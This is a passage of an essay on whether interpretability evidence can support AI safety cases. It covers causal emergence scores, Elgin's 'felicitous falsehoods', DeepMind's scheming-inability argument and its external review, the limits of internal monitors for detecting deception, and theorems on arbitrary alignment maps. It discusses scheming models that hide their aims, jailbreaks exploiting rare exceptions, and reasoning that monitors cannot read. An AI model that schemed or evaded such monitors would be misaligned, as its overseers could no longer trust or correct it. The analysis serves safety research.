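No published study appears to have computed EI or the 2.0 score for a language model. In 2020, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel measured EI in artificial neural networks and found that it changes as the networks learn. Hoel suggests that the new theory could help with AI interpretability and safety, but he analyses small Markov chains in the 2025 paper, and the largest systems in *Engineering Emergence* have 40 states. Other work on emergence in AI uses different criteria. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) suggests looking for internal abstractions that make prediction and problem solving more efficient.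 *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) favours measures that split information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts.

The calculation would be hard to carry out on a language model. Ten yes/no units have 1,024 joint states, and there are far too many ways to group them to check each one. Real activations take many more than two values, so a researcher would first have to decide how finely to divide them and what range to allow. Setting the network to each state equally often would also put it mostly into states that no prompt produces, so the score might be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

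If someone overcame these problems and found that "refusing" and "complying" score higher than the activations, a certifier would learn that, averaged over the interventions in the calculation, the details inside each group make little difference to what happens next. That would be a good reason to build monitors around the two groups and test them first.

A high causal score for the grouped description would be weak evidence about rare failures. Consider a larger version of the 16-state system, in which the "refusing" group has a million states. All but one lead to state 1, which refuses forever, and the exception leads to a "complying" state that leads only to itself. The grouped description scores 0.99999, against almost 0 for the detailed one. Its score is high because the exception is rare and Hoel's definition averages over the group, but one exception can be enough for a jailbreak.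 A certifier who wanted a number from this literature should therefore ask for Liu and Zhang's largest disagreement, which is 0.999999 here.

A high score doesn't indicate safety. A model that refuses every request scores 0 because no state makes any difference to the outcome, while a model that reliably complies with dangerous requests and refuses harmless ones can score 1.

If the calculation covers every state, a grouped score of exactly 1 rules out exceptions, because every low-level state in a group must then lead with certainty to the same next group. But anyone with a complete table of transitions could look up the failures directly. A developer who samples 10,000 of the million states would miss the exception 99% of the time and still get an estimated score of exactly 1, although the sample supports only the usual 3/n bound on the failure rate.

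## The view that the decision should set the level

Some philosophers and engineers hold that a description only has to be true enough for the decision at hand. They agree with Williams and colleagues that no level is privileged. Kim looks for the level at which causes operate, and Hoel scores levels by their causal strength. Both want an answer that holds whatever the description is for, and these philosophers and engineers doubt that there is one.

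How accurate a map needs to be, for example, depends on the decision it is used for. The usual map of an underground railway gets distances and directions wrong, but passengers can rely on it to decide where to change trains. Nobody should use it to decide where to dig a new tunnel. Its actual accuracy is the same for both decisions.

### Felicitous falsehoods

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends this idea in her 2017 book *True Enough*. Her term "felicitous falsehood" covers simplifications that are inaccurate but help people understand something by leaving details out. Physicists use them when they reason about frictionless surfaces, ideal gases and rigid bodies. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) distinguish them from useful assumptions, which people adopt to continue reasoning and which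 may turn out to be true. A felicitous falsehood is inaccurate on purpose. "The network classifies the request, then refuses" might be one, since it leaves out billions of multiplications to show a pattern in them.

The same paper turns Elgin's idea into a procedure for people who decide whether to deploy an AI system. They identify the simplifications in the safety case and classify each as a felicitous falsehood, a useful assumption, or grounds for a defeater (a doubt that could overturn the argument).

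The standard of "true enough" works best for simple physical systems, where we know how far a simplification departs from the truth and when it breaks down, and can check both against the system itself. An engineer who treats a steel beam as rigid can calculate how far it bends and what load would make the bending matter.

Claims about AI models rarely meet this standard. Barrett and colleagues say that if a system exists but nobody can test it exhaustively, we know the size of the error only within the range of the tests. Beyond that range, we rely on the simplification itself to predict what will happen. A language model in public use fits this description, because users can send it inputs unlike any that testers tried. Nobody can measure a system that hasn't been built yet, so the case has to rest on earlier systems and on theory.

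Decision-makers following the procedure also list what they don't understand and record whether the decision depends on each gap. If it doesn't, the gap counts as "felicitous ignorance". For example, someone may not know how an evaluation works internally but may need only its result. A reviewer could ignore a network's weights on the same grounds. But a person who doesn't understand a detail may be badly placed to judge whether the decision depends on it. Decision-makers can defer to an expert, but they must then say why they trust the expert's judgement.

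### Two trials of the method

In the first trial, an imaginary company called RobotCorp makes robots that share workspaces with people. It wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The team considered building on a published Google DeepMind argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. That argument relies on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and the circumstances it is running in).

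The second trial used the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current methods would cause a catastrophe for civilisation. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

| Trial | Simplification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| RobotCorp | An AI's stealth is equivalent to a human's | Too little evidence; defeater |
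| RobotCorp | Oversight works as well on AI as on people | Withdrawn and replaced |
| RobotCorp | Situational awareness consists of three listed components | Too little evidence; defeater |
| RobotCorp | A model without stealth and situational awareness can't do unacceptable harm | Too little evidence; defeater |
| Book | Capability grows with computing power and data | Accepted for the past, with a doubt about the future |
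| Book | Nobody can inspect or list all the goals a model has learned | Accepted |
| Book | Models trained by reinforcement learning seek power | Accepted |
| Book | A powerful misaligned system hides its aims until it is confident of winning | Accepted |

Oddly, the simplifications about a future superintelligence did better than those about an existing coding agent. This is probably because the RobotCorp team could ask for evidence about a real model and real oversight, and found too little. Nobody can compare the other four simplifications with a superintelligence. The team cites theory and some experiments in their favour, but doesn't say how large the errors might be and gives few conditions under which the simplifications would fail. "Accepted" therefore means much less here than it would for the rigid beam. The claim about learned goals may not be false, since its supporters would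 say that it is true of current methods.

The rejected simplifications were more useful, because they changed the decision. RobotCorp first asked whether to deploy the model for general use, but ended up asking whether to fund safeguards and tests for a coding agent that only its product developers would use. The draft safety case has to show that, over three months, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, defined as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The decision determined how precise the safety case had to be, but the 1 in 10,000 figure still needed a justification, because the team admits that it never derived it.

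### Whether to start from the top

If the decision sets the level, many safety decisions might not need a description of a model's smallest parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) defends this conclusion by comparing AI models with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't add up the contribution of every neuron. The article criticises mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the neurons and circuits behind a model's behaviour, for starting from the smallest parts instead of a higher level of description.

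Part of the case is that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The explanation would be more than a billion times smaller. If so short a text captured what the model does, we could presumably have built a far smaller model.

The remaining evidence is that several interpretability methods have performed poorly in tests. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drive a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that handle a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those components did worse when the task's format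 changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a small number of active features, were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

AI Frontiers instead recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. The refusal direction is one such pattern. Under this approach, developers would still examine a model's internals but describe them in larger units.

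The article also warns that compression discards edge cases, where the risks often lie. This is a serious objection to short mechanistic explanations, but it applies equally to the alternative. A feature's strength reduces a whole layer of activations to one number, which can hide an exception, as it did in the altered refusal network. The comparison with weather is also weaker than it seems, because forecasters find out the next day whether they were right and have corrected their methods over many thousands of forecasts. A developer who claims that a model almost never helps with a chemical attack can't wait for that many outcomes.

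Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why mechanisms might be worth looking for anyway. Training data contain regularities because the world does. A network that does well on new data must have learned some of these regularities, which make a shorter description possible. For example, one equation and a starting position give a pendulum's position at any later time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the steps by which a network reaches its answers already form an implicit explanation of those answers, which researchers can try to extract. This answers part of the argument from size, because the explanation has to cover only how the network generalises, not everything it has stored.

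This means an explanation can be right or wrong. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm. This is the middle of the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982, between the goal of the computation and its physical implementation.

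Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition compares intermediate values on a chosen range of inputs, which may not be strict enough. If we may translate activations before comparing them, an explanation built on the earlier yes/no variable for which of two inputs is larger would pass, even though that variable fails an interchange intervention. They also require explanations to be causal, which should rule this one out, but then the interventions rule it out rather than the comparison of intermediate values.

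They admit that their programme depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They also don't expect every part of a network to be a tidy algorithm, since some models memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. They expect structure where a network generalises well, which matters to a certifier because a jailbreak may exploit a place where it doesn't. Neither a short mechanism nor a single direction is likely to describe those places.

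### An argument from measured abilities

Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, which Phuong and colleagues published in 2025, uses neither mechanisms nor features. It has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

The evidence for the first premise is earlier literature and the company's own threat analysis. The evidence for the second is the model's performance on test tasks that stand in for real ones. The argument is therefore an inability argument, and it avoids the harder question of whether the model has the goals its developers intended.

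*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who worked about a day a week for three months. They found the safety case unusually clear and praised DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they couldn't tell which decision it was meant to support. It might have contributed to the release of Gemini 2.5 or been purely research. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by a company with some 185,000 employees. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to supply their own thresholds, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.

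People who think the decision should set the level consider these gaps fundamental, because without a stated decision nobody can say whether the evidence is good enough for it.

The reviewers gave two counterexamples to the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Neither case required stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike case is enough. Phuong and colleagues had supported their premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike's employees did so by accident.

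For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers because they thought the probabilities too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack them in deployment. One reason is that a deployed model may have tools, memory and accumulated context that the tested model lacked. Barrett and colleagues add that the human scores used for comparison were noisy, and that the comparison with humans reversed on two of the five tasks.

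They also found the argument doesn't transfer to a customer. It assumes the model works under Google's oversight, but a company like RobotCorp buys it without that oversight. RobotCorp's limit of $10 million is also a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold. The same description of the model could therefore be true enough for Google but not for its customer.

Such arguments may not hold for long either. They rely on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to increase one of these, situational awareness, because it makes products more useful. After a 2026 security incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Barrett and colleagues concluded that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems.

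### Whether internal evidence can find deception

The external reviewers also complained that the tests observe behaviour, while the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous capability. This seems to be a reason for developers to look inside the model. A deceptive model could give whatever answers its testers wanted, but faking its internal processing would presumably be much harder.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once accepted this reasoning but rejected it in 2025. He thinks internal methods share the faults that its supporters find in behavioural tests. Networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. If researchers find no circuit for deception, they may have missed one. Nanda doubts that either approach will be highly reliable against systems far more capable than people,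 with, say, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He concedes that this is a forecast about research and that a breakthrough could prove it wrong.

Nanda still wants developers to use internal evidence as one part of a portfolio. Its value depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the other evidence. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal monitor misses 20%. If the failures are independent, together they miss only 2%. If the monitor misses every deceptive model that the tests miss, together they still miss 10%. So a mediocre monitor can be worth having, but a safety case that relies on it needs evidence about the overlap as well as about each method's accuracy.

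Critics have replied that researchers might not need to understand everything, because if they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest. Sceptics answer that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address. Nanda adds that unexplained content can get through unnoticed if an explanation is imprecise.

Another objection is that companies put much more effort into training what a commercial model says than academics put into the models they study. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work in the laboratory and fail on a product, while the product's internals remain informative. Nanda agrees that commercial training puts this pressure on what models say, but thinks some behavioural methods can still work.

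One of the methods he favours, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, has since become less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings strengthen the case for monitoring activations, but Nanda's point about reliability still stands, because activation monitors don't become more accurate when written reasoning becomes less dependable.

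Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards choosing their methods to suit the problem. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it studies models at several levels of abstraction.

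### What release decisions have rested on

Developers' published reasons for release decisions in late 2026 mostly concern behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with their release on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the summary, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred to the company's August risk report. Neither statement of the rating mentions measurements of activations.

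Internal evidence has been more clearly useful for investigating failures after they happen. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in investigating incidents, where the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Finding the cause of a known failure is easier than certifying that there are no unknown ones, because the investigator already has the input that produced the failure and can intervene on the activations to see what would have prevented it.

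One observed failure can be enough for a developer to withhold a model's release, even if the developer doesn't know the mechanism behind it. Releasing the model, however, requires a claim about cases nobody has seen.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project for a team of six. One of its questions is whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning if a model tried to undermine its developers' control. NPR's *OpenAI announces new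 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme's access was much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

These projects also widen the range of decisions that need evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from a company's own use of a model, often long before public release. A description accurate enough for the release decision may therefore come too late to inform a more important, earlier decision.

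### What "true enough" still requires

The altered refusal network refuses at strengths above 4 unless the first activation exceeds 6. Whether a description of the network can leave out this exception depends on the decision it will be used for. Suppose the exception occurs in one of every 1,000 high-strength cases. A company predicting how many refusals its support staff will hear about can ignore it. But if users send 10,000 dangerous requests a day that produce high strength, the network answers about ten of them, so anyone certifying that it won't help make nerve agents can't ignore the exception.

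The decision determines how much failure is tolerable, and one failure in 1,000 is tolerable for the first purpose but not for the second. Someone still has to measure the actual rate and decide whether an average is the right measure when a single answer could kill many people. The measured rate also describes only the requests used to measure it. Among prompts that an attacker chose to trigger the exception, the rate could be close to 100%.

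Another risk is that people will fit the decision to the evidence they already have. RobotCorp narrowed its decision for good reasons, but a developer under commercial pressure could do the same to make an awkward result irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether a case is coherent only because someone has narrowed the system's boundary. A reviewer can apply that test only if the developer states the decision before collecting the evidence, or at least records each change and the reason for it.

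The view is a good guide to which details a safety case may leave out, and it explains why one description can suit Google and not its customer. But it doesn't show that any particular description is accurate enough. To show that, a developer needs a measure of error that suits the harm and a reason to expect the error to stay small on untested inputs. The developer also has to show that the description fits the network, because someone who can choose freely how to translate activations into high-level terms can make almost any description appear to fit.

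## Whether a match means anything when the mapping is unrestricted

To claim that a network matches a high-level model, a researcher has to choose an alignment map between them. If any map is allowed, the match may result more from the map than from the network. Philosophers of mind faced this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to say what makes a physical object a computer.

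### Rocks, walls and programs

Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B in four steps, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we map r₁ and r₃ to A, and r₂ and r₄ to B, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. We could do the same with any other program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, if any such mapping is allowed, every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that a wall could be said to run a word processor. Both were attacking the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program.

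David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that this translation of a rock's states into a program's states covers only what the rock happened to do. A program also has rules for inputs it never received and states it never entered. Chalmers therefore considered automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a system must have a separate part for each component, and those parts must affect one another as the program's rules require, even in cases that never arise. The rock fails because we can't change one component of its supposed state and get the result the program's rules specify.

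Causal abstraction imposes both requirements. Each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables, and the consistency equation covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. But Geiger and colleagues acknowledge in their account of computation that a stronger triviality argument now applies to networks that meet both requirements.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the alignment map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The proof needs five assumptions:

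- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost certainly holds for transformers, the design behind current language models, when their weights are random and we ignore rounding.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every word in their vocabulary.
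- The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly on every input.

The small network that returns the larger of two numbers shows how the proof works. It outputs half the sum of its three activations, and on real inputs Y₁ and Y₂ are never both positive. The yes/no model failed when we copied Y₁ and Y₂ from a run on (5, 3) into a run on (3, 5), because the network returned 5 instead of 3. If the inputs are whole numbers, a free choice of map removes the failure:

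1. Translate the three activations into three new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input on its own. This is possible because a single real number can encode any entry on a list. Let the first coordinate stand for the yes/no variable.
2. Copy the first coordinate from the run on (5, 3) into the run on (3, 5). The first coordinate now identifies (5, 3) and the other two identify (3, 5). No input produces this mixture, so we are free to decide which activations it translates back into.
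3. The high-level model predicts 3. Choose activations that no input produces and that make the network output 3, such as (1, 1, 4).
4. Do the same for every other mixture, with different activations each time. We never run out, because (0.5, 0.5, 5) and infinitely many other settings also give 3.

The yes/no model now passes every such test, although the network has not changed. Whoever built the map worked out the high-level model's output for each swap and then looked for activations that would produce it. Franklin-Hall's objection to proportionality also relied on a free choice of variables.

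According to the theorem, every network that performs a task and meets the other assumptions has a perfect match with every algorithm for that task. Finding a match therefore shows, at most, that the network performs the task, which ordinary testing could have shown. The theorem covers only algorithms with the right outputs, so it doesn't imply that a model that answers every request matches "classify, then refuse".

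### Matches in untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained different kinds of maps and measured IIA on swaps held out of training. The simplest maps used the network's units as they were, and others rotated the activations. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can bend the activation space in complicated ways, but only through steps that can be undone.

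One experiment used the pair-comparison task and a network with three layers of 16 units. When the map was restricted to rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found earlier. Using reversible networks as maps instead gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. The earlier conclusion that the two equalities are present in one layer but not another therefore depended on the restriction to rotations. Sutter and colleagues also tried an untrained network with random weights. The most complex map still reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

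Their other main experiment used the Pythia language models, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The task is to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another. If the two people are Kristi and Juana, and Kristi is the giver, the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to choose the answer.

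Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly when their weights were random. It also matched the trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, though less accurately.

In the largest model, the ability appeared after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, and rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

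The theorem does not cover these matches, because it assumes that the network can do the task. A random network still preserves information about the sentence, so a flexible map can learn to compute the right name and then set activations that make the remaining layers produce it. Even rotations sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map had partly learned the task.

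Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find some of the maps that the theorem guarantees. For example, an algorithm that copies the first object in the pair task and computes everything else from it stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible networks were too small. But ordinary training found the other matches, so the difficulty of the search is not a dependable safeguard against meaningless matches. Testing a map on new cases may be a better safeguard, since a map trained with one set of names did badly on another.

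### Many explanations of one network

Even with simple maps, a network can have many perfect explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true and then ruling out the case where both are, or checking whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

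The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search almost exhaustively, and they did so from both ends:

- Starting from the network, they removed units and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed the logic gates that each unit's activations could represent. The average circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.
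- Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and tried every way of assigning their variables to groups of units. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, and both formulas had at least one.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from the algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

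These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. They listed only 56 formulas that compute XOR within the network's depth. They also point out that physicists use rival formulations of classical mechanics that describe different entities and make identical predictions. For a safety case, rival explanations matter if they differ on something the case relies on. Two explanations that place a variable in different units might both predict the network's outputs but imply different places to attach a monitor.

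In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. Their test compares two networks without first explaining either. It produces variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, then checks how often the network's activations are closer to its variant's than to the other network's. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

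Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates, and 100 networks implemented each method. Networks that implemented the same method scored high against each other. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against the counting methods. On the task with two names, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 against each other, Pythia models scored 0.92, and the score between the two families was 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

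A developer might use such a test to study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But a high score shows only that the two networks share an explanation, so a mistake in explaining the small model would carry over to the larger one. The test also can't provide independent support for restricting maps to linear ones, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's.

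### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The proof then fails, because a linear map can't send each mixture to whatever activations give the right answer. But researchers must justify this restriction, and they usually appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts along straight directions or in flat subspaces.

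There are some reasons to believe that networks store information linearly. Later layers can easily read information stored this way, so a linear map is more likely to pick out something the network uses. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy during training, while the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how training produces consistent concept directions in simple linear networks. In realistic networks, however, the consistency can fall as well as rise during training, and it levels off well short of the ideal.

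Language models represent some concepts in more complicated shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week and a helix for numbers. These cases are compatible with a looser version of the hypothesis, because a circle can lie in a plane that a linear map can isolate. But if a model stores a concept in a curved form that no flat subspace separates from the rest, a linear search will miss it. This is a serious risk when a developer claims that a model lacks some dangerous internal variable.

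A linear search can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and one of its layers holds two activations. The later layers read t, the tens digit of the answer. They ignore c, which is 1 if the sum involves carrying a one and −1 if it doesn't. For 27 + 64 = 91, c is 1 and t is 9. For 18 + 11 = 29, c is −1 and t is 2. Someone proposes that the later layers use the carry to work out the tens digit, and offers this map:

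u = c
v = t − c/2

The map is linear and reversible. If we copy u from the run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64, v stays at 8.5 and t becomes 8.5 − 0.5 = 8. The network outputs 81, which is what the proposal predicts if we remove the carry. If we copy u from 27 + 64 into 18 + 11 instead, v stays at 2.5, t becomes 3 and the network outputs 39. Every swap gives the predicted answer, although the later layers never read c, because the map links c to t and changing u therefore changes t.

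Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a variable a parasite feature and found one for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could produce a match for the carry, though rotations alone could not. Removing those two dimensions from the activations lowered the model's accuracy on these sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on them for addition. It isn't proof, because networks sometimes compensate for parts that researchers remove.

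Sutter, Yao and colleagues used the same kind of map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1b preferred a singular or a plural verb, a rule that English doesn't have. They also prove that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions. But rotations worked less well than the slightly richer maps in both experiments, so a narrower class of maps gives some protection.

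Researchers might eventually derive the right class of maps instead of assuming it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies which changes of representation are certain to preserve an abstraction. But it assumes the abstraction is correct to begin with, so it can't show that the original match was genuine.

### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues largely accept the theorem. They still count a contrived match as implementation, because the map lets us control the network. Every change to the high-level model has a corresponding operation on the network that produces the predicted effect, and we can carry out one such operation without disturbing the other variables. They ask for stricter maps only when we want to predict how the network will behave on new inputs or after further training, since a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to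 help with that.

They are right about control. If we write (1, 1, 4) into the network that picks the larger number, it returns 3, and u does change the answers in the addition example. An engineer who only wanted to steer a model could use either map. But we could choose (1, 1, 4) only because we already knew what the network would output. Building the proof's map requires that knowledge for every mixture, and nobody has it for a large model.

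A safety case also has to cover what the model does when nobody is intervening on its internal states. Suppose a developer shows that setting a "dangerous request" variable always produces a refusal. If the mapping is contrived, that variable may play no part in the model's ordinary refusals, and the experiment doesn't show how the model responds to a dangerous request from a user. Geiger and colleagues would agree that a claim about those responses needs predictive evidence, so we can leave open whether a contrived match counts as "implementation".

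### Penalising complicated maps

Another reply is to allow any map but penalize complicated ones. For example, a researcher could add the bits needed to describe the map to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. The map in the proof would score very badly, because it amounts to a list of every mixture with the activations chosen for it.

It is hard to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the concept on its own instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed remedies such as measuring how much a probe could memorise and how long a description it needed, but according to the 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question.

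A penalty on complexity also does little against parasite features, because they can require only a small change to the map. The map in the addition example adds a single number, ½, to the simplest map possible. A preference for simplicity doesn't pick out one explanation either, since Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Reporting how IIA changes with the complexity of the map is more informative than reporting a single score. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, only the most complex map matched reliably before training, but maps with one or two layers were enough later in training. This suggests that training gave the network something the map had previously needed to supply. A score from the eight-layer map alone would not have shown this difference.

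### What a reported match needs in a safety case

Suppose a developer reports that a model matches the algorithm "classify the request, then refuse if it is dangerous" with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 98%. This figure counts as evidence only if the developer fixed the class of maps beforehand and ran the same search on an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network scores 96%, the search could have produced nearly the same result without any training, whereas a score of 50% means the match depends on something the model learned in training.

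*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and count how many (k) score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). If none of 99 randomised networks scores as well as the trained one, the p-value is 0.01. With the eight-layer map on the Pythia task, most randomised networks would do about as well as the trained one, and the p-value would be far too high to support any claim.

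The developer has to fix the class of maps in advance because trying several classes and reporting the best result makes a false match more likely. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common measures of sparse autoencoder quality did not always separate trained networks from random ones. A developer who cites such a measure as evidence that a feature represents refusal therefore also needs to show how a random network scores on it.

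A parasite feature can still pass the baseline. An untrained network can't add, so it probably has no direction that raises an answer by ten, and the carry feature in Llama would pass easily. The same could happen with refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a linear map could link them even in a model that decides whether to refuse based on some other cue, such as a request's tone. The developer should therefore also remove the proposed classification variable and check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. If it does, either the model wasn't using the variable or a backup mechanism has taken over, and the safety case has to establish which.

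### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test each class of maps on networks whose algorithms they already know. Sun and Toneva's 600 networks show that many such networks can be built. For each network, researchers would also need decoys, which are algorithms that give the same outputs but that the network doesn't run. They could then measure how often a search accepts the true algorithm and how often it accepts a decoy. If rotations accepted nearly all the true algorithms and few of the decoys, a match under rotations would be good evidence. If every class that accepted the true algorithms also accepted most of the decoys, even a high IIA would be of little use for choosing between explanations.

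Hand-built networks may store their variables more neatly than trained ones, so linear maps could work on them and still be inadequate for language models. Researchers could show that linear maps are inadequate by finding one variable in a trained language model that only a non-linear map can isolate, that the same search doesn't find in untrained models, and whose removal damages the behaviour it is supposed to control.

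## How much mismatch a safety claim can tolerate

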